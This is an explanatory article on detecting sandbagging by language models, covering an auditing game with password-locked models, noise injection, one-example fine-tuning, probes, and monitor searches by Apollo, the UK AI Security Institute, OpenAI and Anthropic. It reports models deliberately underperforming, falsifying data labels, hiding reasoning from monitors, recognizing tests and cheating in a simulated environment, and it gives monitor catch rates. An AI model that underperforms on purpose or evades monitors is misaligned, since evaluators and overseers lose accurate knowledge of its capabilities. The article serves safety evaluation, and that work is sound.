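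The honest models' transcripts also contained much that looked like evidence of deliberate underperformance. An automated agent accused Baobab partly because its score of 49.9 percent was so close to 50. In one of Maple's 3,200 games of tic-tac-toe, the model adopted a melodramatic character that threatened to break out of its "virtual dungeon". Taylor and colleagues concede that this makes it debatable whether Maple was benign. But anyone who reads thousands of transcripts will probably find something alarming, so investigators need to know how often it would appear if the model were honest.

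The auditors did notice Oak's method of sandbagging, which was to repeatedly make faulty requests to the software tools in the hacking exercise. But the reference model made some similar mistakes, so this raised their suspicion only moderately.

### A small model that looked too large

Yew was the same 8-billion-parameter Llama that the auditors were using as their reference, except that the red team had inserted 300 layers that pass on their input unchanged. These layers raised the parameter count to 73 billion and made the model slower to run. In the first phase, the auditors gave Yew the highest probability of sandbagging of all five models.

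Yew drew suspicion partly because it repeated commands that had already failed. The reference model does this too, because it is the same model. Except in tic-tac-toe games that ran out of time, the total variation distance between Yew's answers and the reference model's was 0, so comparing them could not provide any evidence against Yew.

According to Taylor and colleagues, the auditors assumed that the suspects would be more capable than the reference and grew suspicious when Yew was not. The assumption was reasonable, since few honest models with 73 billion parameters perform like one with 8 billion, and a model's size is therefore relevant evidence. But the auditors could have weighed that evidence before reading any transcripts, and the transcripts added nothing to it, though they seemed to confirm the suspicion.

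Yew's close resemblance to the reference would not have shown whether it was sandbagging either, because a sandbagger that imitated the reference perfectly would look the same as a model that was really that weak.

### Changing the prompt

The auditors also looked for prompts that would raise a sandbagging model's score. They tried 16 system prompts on each model. Some encouraged careful work, while others consisted of Bible verses or instructions to underperform. The auditors reasoned that Bible verses should not raise an honest model's score, so an improvement would be suspicious.

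Honest models often improved with the prompts. Yew and the reference model gained more than Cedar did, and different honest models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how much a suspect should gain. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference between the average gains on tests where a model was sandbagging and those on tests where it was not.

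An example of a finished task can be even more misleading than a strange prompt. When the auditors showed Maple a transcript of a successful game of tic-tac-toe, its score rose from 5 to 48 percent, and they took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. But the opponent always replied with the same moves, so the transcript gave Maple moves it could copy to succeed, as well as some help with using the game's tools.

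Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking exercise by 8 points, which led the auditors to put the probability of sandbagging on that test at 75 percent. But they had so many prompts, models and tests that they could not repeat each measurement often enough to be confident in it. Their attempts to get the models to incriminate themselves also failed, and later analysis found that the sandbaggers did so no more often than the honest models.

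### Adding noise to the model

Even when two models give the same answers, it may be possible to tell them apart by changing the models themselves. If they work differently inside, the same change may affect them differently. One such change is to add small random amounts to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* proposes testing for sandbagging by injecting random noise into a model. The noise should damage an honest model's performance. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever makes the model hold back before it destroys the underlying skill, so the score may rise and then fall.

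The researchers increased the noise in about 100 small steps and repeated this with five random sets of noise. They divided the model's best score with noise by its score without noise, so a ratio of 1 means noise never helped. The table gives some of the ratios for each model when it was trying and when it was underperforming.

| Model | Why it underperformed | Test | Trying | Underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
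| Phi-3-medium | Instruction | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction | WMDP | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Instruction | MMLU | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | School mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Password lock | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | Penalty for a high score | School mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

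The ratio was higher for the underperforming version in every combination of model and test. A simple classifier using only this ratio correctly identified about 96 percent of cases, including cases from models it was not trained on.

A model's ratio can be high even if no hidden skill came back. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 is possible only if its original score was below 10 percent, far below chance on four-option questions. Noise that only scrambled its answers would have raised its score to about 25 percent, giving a ratio of about 10 if it started at 2.4 percent.

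Choosing the best of many scores also inflates the ratio. Suppose a model guesses at random on 100 four-option questions, and the noise reshuffles its guesses on each attempt. The best of 500 attempts will score about 38 or 39 percent, which is about 1.5 times the 25 percent expected from guessing. The honest models in the experiment changed much less, but they could already answer most of the questions correctly. The experiment compared each underperforming model with the same model doing its best. An auditor would need to know how noise affects a different model that is genuinely weak and starts from the same low score.

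The result for Mistral Large is more convincing. The model had read that a high arithmetic score would have bad consequences, but it had not been told to fail. Its accuracy on 30 word problems rose from about 67 to 100 percent in two of the noisy versions, and in those versions its written reasoning no longer mentioned the consequences of a high score. A model with a real accuracy of 67 percent would get all 30 right only about once in 190,000 attempts. However, this is a single case with few questions, and the researchers caution that noise may work less well on difficult tasks, where the skill itself may be easier to disrupt.

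Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method on Cedar and Oak after the game, and the effect was much weaker. The average ratio was 1.09 when the models were sandbagging and 1.04 when they were performing well. The ratios varied so much that, if they followed bell curves, a randomly chosen sandbagged test would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen test where the model performed well only about two times in three. In the same researchers' experiments, models instructed to underperform typically had ratios of about 2.

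Adding noise also improved Cedar and Oak when their passwords were present. Training had slightly damaged some of their skills, and the ratio was higher where a model had fallen further below the original Llama, with or without the password. Improvement under noise may therefore show that a model could do better, but in these models it could not distinguish deliberate underperformance from accidental damage.

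### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the auditors could train the models to do the tests properly. For each model and test, they looked for a question the model kept getting wrong and Claude Opus 4 got right. They trained the model repeatedly on Claude's answer to that one question, saved several versions during training and kept the one with the highest score on the whole test. They hoped that a single example would stop a model from holding back but would not teach an honest model much.

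The table shows the change in percentage points. It includes measurements that Taylor and colleagues made after the game. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Model | Reasoning | Programming | Hacking | Science | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging) | +17 | +9 | +28 | +17 | +41 |
| Oak (sandbagging on hacking) | +7 | +6 | +36 | +5 | – |
| Baobab (honest) | 0 | +2 | – | +10 | +70 |
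| Maple (honest) | 0 | 0 | – | +5 | +54 |
| Yew (honest) | +6 | 0 | +7 | +9 | – |
| Reference (honest) | +10 | +8 | +4 | +6 | +3 |

The training greatly improved Cedar's scores wherever it had been sandbagging heavily, and took it slightly above the scores it achieved with its password. These gains raised the auditors' suspicion of Cedar from 25 to 96 percent. Maple's small gains on most tests helped lower their suspicion of it.

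Gains by honest models made the method less reliable for detection. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the auditors continued to accuse it. The reference model, which was known to be honest, gained 10 points on the reasoning puzzles. Tic-tac-toe was useless for detection because one demonstration again gave the models a sequence of moves to copy.

With tic-tac-toe excluded, a rule that flagged any gain above 15 points would have caught both sandbaggers and none of the honest models in the table. But that threshold was chosen with knowledge of which models were sandbagging, and four honest models are too few to show how often other honest models would exceed it.

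A large gain also doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercise by 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by 36. Some of the larger gain may have come from Oak learning to use the tools correctly. Training had made it worse at this, even with its password.

The auditors did not have time to train any model on the hacking exercise, so they never saw Oak's gain. They tried demonstrations of reasoning and programming instead, which did not raise Oak's hacking score. But a single science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking exercise and by 41 at tic-tac-toe. A demonstration on one subject can therefore reveal a model that underperforms broadly, but if a model underperforms only on a narrow task, the auditor may need a correct example of that task.

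Such examples may not exist for open-ended tasks like research, where it is hard to define a perfect answer. The UK AI Security Institute adds that outside testers often don't have permission to train the models they examine.

Evaluators who can train a model don't first have to decide whether it is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train their models on examples from the dangerous-capability tests and then measure what the models can do. This corrects for poor elicitation as well as sandbagging. The Institute still considers detection important, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

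A model with its own reasons to hold back could also resist this training. Taylor and colleagues suggest it might perform well when it suspected it was in training and go back to underperforming elsewhere. They did not test this, and neither Cedar nor Oak had a goal to protect.

Auditors with access to a model's internal activity can also train simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize dishonesty from it. Probes gave elevated scores for Cedar on many tests, which arguably made them the best method of the first phase, but double negatives triggered them in Baobab and they failed on Oak. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on the Cedar result.

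### Imitation without special training

The auditors' task was unusually difficult because the red team had chosen the tests, trained the sandbaggers directly and designed two of the honest models to behave strangely. In the trial game, where the honest models were ordinary public ones, the auditors gave none of them more than a 30 percent chance of sandbagging. An auditor examining a normal commercial model might therefore raise fewer false alarms than the auditors did in the final game.

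In other respects, the game may have been too easy, because password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. Both final sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, so nobody knows whether one demonstration would work as well on other model families. The two games included only ten models and one group of auditors, and the researchers tested several methods only after they knew the answers.

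The greatest uncertainty is whether a model could imitate a weaker one this well without special training. Training taught Cedar when to underperform and which mistakes to make, so it did not have to work out either for itself. A model acting for its own reasons would have to recognize the tests that matter, choose a plausible level of ability and predict a weaker model's answers, including the reasoning behind the wrong ones.

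A model asked to imitate a weaker one may not be able to do it convincingly. GPT-5.6, for example, kept its high score when researchers asked it to imitate a much smaller model. Tarun's deliberate-looking mistakes also came from a model that invented errors instead of copying real ones.

Precise imitation would be hard even for a model that understood the task. In the earlier example, the honest model put 25 percent of its wrong answers on D. Over 1,000 wrong answers, an imitator would have to put less than about 25.3 percent on D to keep the best test's detection rate within 10 points of its false-positive rate. It would need similar precision in every other habit an evaluator might measure. Cedar's success shows that such precision is unnecessary if the evaluator doesn't know what to compare the model with. Evaluators with records of many honest models of different sizes would be harder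 to fool than those with records of only one.

Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably could not sandbag and reliably avoid detection without specific training, though they give no strong assurance of this. They think the best hope of catching an untrained model is that it would have to plan. If it has to work out in writing which questions to miss and how a weaker model would miss them, an evaluator can read the plan. This works only if the model's written reasoning honestly reflects how it reaches its answers and the task is too hard to do without writing anything down.

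## Have these signs been found in frontier models that were not told to underperform?

Frontier models have underperformed without being told to, but the clear cases come from experiments that gave them a reason to do so. The UK AI Security Institute found no cases of deliberate underperformance when it searched the records of its own capability tests. Researchers doing such searches mostly look for a plan to underperform in what the model writes, and look much less at patterns in its scores.

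### Models with a reason to fail

The best-known experiment is the one mentioned earlier, from *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. Models with the goal of advancing mathematics research took a multiplication test. They read beforehand, in documentation, that a score above 50 percent would rule out their deployment and that developers would train a high scorer to forget arithmetic. For comparison, the models also took the test with a reason to do well.

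Three models did significantly worse when a high score would have bad consequences:

| Model | Accuracy with a reason to do well | Accuracy with a reason to do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 34% |
| o1 | 82% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 20% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop in score makes sense as a strategy. On average, o1 still scored above the limit, so it would often have lost its arithmetic ability anyway. Claude 3 Opus was already below the limit and gained nothing by doing worse. These results fit the other evidence that models can lower a score more easily than they can control it.

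Meinke and colleagues did not tell the models to fail, but the goal and the documentation together nearly spelled out the plan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes underperformed even when the prompt contained no goal. The researchers attribute this to a goal of being helpful that the model acquired in training. This is closer to a model sandbagging for its own reasons, although the researchers still supplied the threat.

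Later results vary. OpenAI's o3 also underperformed on the chemistry test mentioned earlier, but the plain warning in Chaudhary's experiment had little effect.

OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, compared with 36 of 100 runs for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also ran 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. At Astra's rate in the first test, about 34 of the control runs would have contained false labels, so carelessness is a poor explanation. Astra did poor work on purpose without being told to, although it was corrupting someone's research rather than hiding a skill.

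### A search through real test runs

The most direct search for sandbagging in real evaluations is in the UK AI Security Institute's research update, edited by Bloom and Cooney. The Institute's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 read 2,700 records of models attempting cybersecurity and autonomy tasks between January and March 2025. For each record, which included the model's reasoning, Claude rated the likelihood that the model was underperforming on purpose, had recognized that it was being tested, or was refusing. The researchers had Claude rate each record three times and used the median.

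| Behavior | Records flagged | Confirmed by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 12 | 0 |
| Recognizing the test | 17 | 2 |
| Refusing | 16 | 3 |

To test the monitor, the researchers made about 100 transcripts of models told to show some combination of these behaviors. The monitor caught 84 percent of the sandbagging. However, when the researchers told a model to underperform, they also told it to be explicit about the flaws it added and to leave notes about its strategy. The 84 percent therefore applies to models that write down what they are doing, and a model trying to hide its plan would be harder to catch.

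Another experiment in the same update suggests how much harder detection can be. The researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to do hacking tasks very badly, without asking it to be subtle, and its accuracy fell from 46 to 26 percent. A monitor that read the model's reasoning separated sandbagging from honest work with an AUROC of only 0.74, where random guessing gives 0.5. In some runs, the model wrote an arbitrary string to a file, read the file later and submitted the string as its answer. Honest models that couldn't find the answer also guessed, so the two kinds of failure looked alike. Only 17 runs counted as sandbagging, so the AUROC is imprecise.

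Bloom and Cooney conclude in their update that either the models were not sandbagging in the 2,700 records or the monitor missed it. They guess that models from early 2025 could not reliably keep a plan to sandbag out of their reasoning, but had no way to rule out that possibility.

### What developers look for

Anthropic runs a similar check on its own dangerous-capability tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used a language model to look for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*. The transcripts came from the final model, two partly trained versions, and a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Including partly trained versions is useful because a model might start to underperform only late in training.

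*Sandbagging*, a summary of Anthropic's check of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a review of 1,000 transcripts. In 597 of them, the helpful-only version did biology tasks, because the ordinary model often refuses such tasks and its refusals could be mistaken for sandbagging. In the other 403, the final model did tasks outside biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

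The check included no biology transcripts from the final model, so if that model had learned to underperform in biology and the helpful-only version had not, the check would have missed it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging. The same monitoring found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and occasionally to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, so it can detect some rare misbehavior. But a model that underperforms to look weak has the least reason to do so in everyday work, so this result provides little evidence about how Claude Opus 5 behaves on dangerous-capability tests.

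OpenAI has measured how well its monitors catch sandbagging. It told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 questions from WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. It then checked the questions that a model had answered correctly under normal instructions but wrongly when told to underperform.

One monitor read only the models' reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, this monitor caught nearly 100 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but less than 11 percent of Astra's. On 50 programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

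OpenAI also tested the first stage of the general monitor it uses in practice, which has access to the model's actions and answers as well as its reasoning. On WMDP, this monitor detected almost no sandbagging by either model, even when OpenAI had not asked the model to hide anything. On the programming tasks, it detected less than half of Astra's sandbagging when the model was only told to underperform, and 2.1 percent when the model was also trying to evade the monitor. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

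That conclusion is about what Astra can do, since OpenAI had told it to sandbag. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide, barely changed how often the monitor caught it sandbagging. In a separate hacking experiment, though, a similar notice made Astra write much less reasoning, and it wrote none in some of its successful attacks.

### Low scores without a stated plan

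If a model writes that it will fail on purpose and then fails, evaluators have strong evidence that it underperformed deliberately. With only the scores, they first have to rule out every innocent explanation. Recent system cards contain several low scores that could look suspicious.

Refusals explain some of these low scores. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge related to biological threats, Astra scored 63.3 percent, well below the expert baseline of 80 percent. OpenAI also reports a score of 90 percent that counts refusals and evasive answers as correct, which is the most Astra could have scored had it answered every question. Astra refused or evaded 16 questions. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86 percent, which is above the expert baseline.

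Astra scored 41.4 percent on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, while experts scored 54 percent. Counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score only to 45.4 percent, so refusals do not explain the shortfall. Yet on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 55.8 percent, far above the experts' 31 percent. An evaluator would need to know whether other models show the same contrast between the two tests before treating it as a sign of deliberate underperformance.

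An even stranger result came from a protein test that OpenAI is retiring. In each task, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to identify those that bind to a target, though only one did. Picking one at random would be right 20 percent of the time, but Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0 percent. The less capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent.

The test format is a likely cause of this result, which looks like a score below the answer-key floor, because GPT-5.6 Sol also scored well below 20 percent. OpenAI had not told the models how many of the five proteins bind. If the grading required an exact answer, a model that usually named two or three candidates would score close to zero while doing its best. Some early versions of Astra found the number of binding proteins in a variable whose name included "single_true", one of the flaws that led OpenAI to drop the test.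 An evaluator could check the format explanation by telling the model that there is one correct answer and rerunning the test.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 is comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on many evaluations and better than its predecessor at finding software vulnerabilities, but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A model that deliberately underperformed only on the more dangerous part of a skill would show this pattern. So might a model that had no training aimed specifically at cyber tasks, which Anthropic says is the case for Opus 5.

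Faulty test environments can also cause failures. In one record the UK institute examined, a model had to create a virtual machine and connect to it, but the connection repeatedly timed out. While looking for the cause, the model found files showing that the environment was simulated. It then searched them for the answer but didn't find it. Although the model recognized the test and failed, it was not sandbagging, because it was trying to cheat to get a higher score.

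Even when nothing is broken, an evaluation may fail to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because other prompts, further training or longer attempts might improve the results.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

The value of a negative result depends on how likely the search was to detect sandbagging if it occurred. The table applies four detection rates to a search of 2,700 records, the size of the UK institute's. The second column gives the largest share of records that could be sandbagged while still leaving a 5 percent chance of finding none. The third gives the chance that the monitor would flag none of 100 sandbagged records. Both assume that the monitor's misses are independent.

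| Sandbagged records the monitor catches | Largest share that could plausibly go unnoticed | Chance that all 100 escape |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.13% | Almost zero |
| 11% | 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 2.1% | 5% | 12% |
| 0% | Any share | 100% |

The first rate comes from the institute's validation, and the others come from OpenAI's tests of Astra, which was instructed to evade detection. The lower rates show that the same search might be of little use with a newer model, though they don't describe the models of early 2025.

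Reading more records probably won't help much when a monitor catches only 11 percent of the sandbagged ones. If its misses were independent, the monitor should eventually catch a model that sandbags often. They are unlikely to be, because a model that can keep its plan out of its reasoning on one question can probably do so on the next. A reviewer also has to tell the true cases from the false alarms, which is difficult if the model's mistakes look natural.

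Suppose, as in the earlier base-rate example, that an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 2 percent chance that a model is sandbagging. A clean result lowers that estimate to about 0.3 percent if the check catches 84 percent of sandbagging models, but only to about 1.8 percent if it catches 11 percent.

There are still good reasons to doubt that today's models are secretly sandbagging on a large scale. The first is that they do very well on some of the tests they would have most reason to fail. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI placed it in its highest category of cyber risk. These results are evidence that Astra was not hiding its hacking ability to avoid restrictions. This argument doesn't extend to skills on which a model scored low, and Astra may have done well partly because it had seen the vulnerabilities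 in training.

Repeated testing also makes sandbagging harder. Evaluators often report a model's best result from several attempts, as Bloom and Cooney note in their update. If the model underperforms on all but one attempt, the reported score may be about as high as if it had never underperformed.

Astra seems unable to conceal long reasoning. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while doing programming work, and chose problems that took the model at least 1,000 tokens of output to solve. A monitor that could see everything the model wrote and every action it took always detected this. Sandbagging that required a similar amount of planning would probably leave traces too.

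Choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question takes much less thought, and newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of solving a mathematics problem that takes a human 3.6 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning. The equivalent figure for Astra was 30.9 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems before.

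Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or think about something unrelated to the question. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered a history question correctly.

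These changes undermine the assumption behind most of the searches. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* describes Anthropic as believing that a model might not always mention its sandbagging but is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. The commentary objects that this could stop being true just when models become dangerous. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning has "no good substitute now" and that he is deeply worried by its decline.

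*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also points out that Anthropic's evaluators are largely models from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For example, a Claude evaluator may not recognize another Claude model's mistake as deliberate if the mistake seems natural to it. The paper concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

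Outside testing is also harder because models often recognize the tests. Apollo had three days to examine Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to, but warns that models may behave differently outside a simulation.

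The negative findings are therefore more convincing for the models of early 2025, which usually needed to reason in writing, than for Astra. When a model can underperform without writing down a plan, evaluators have to rely more on its scores. A practical first step would be to compare the final model with its helpful-only version on the same tasks, but this would miss a hidden tendency to underperform if both versions had it, because their scores would match.
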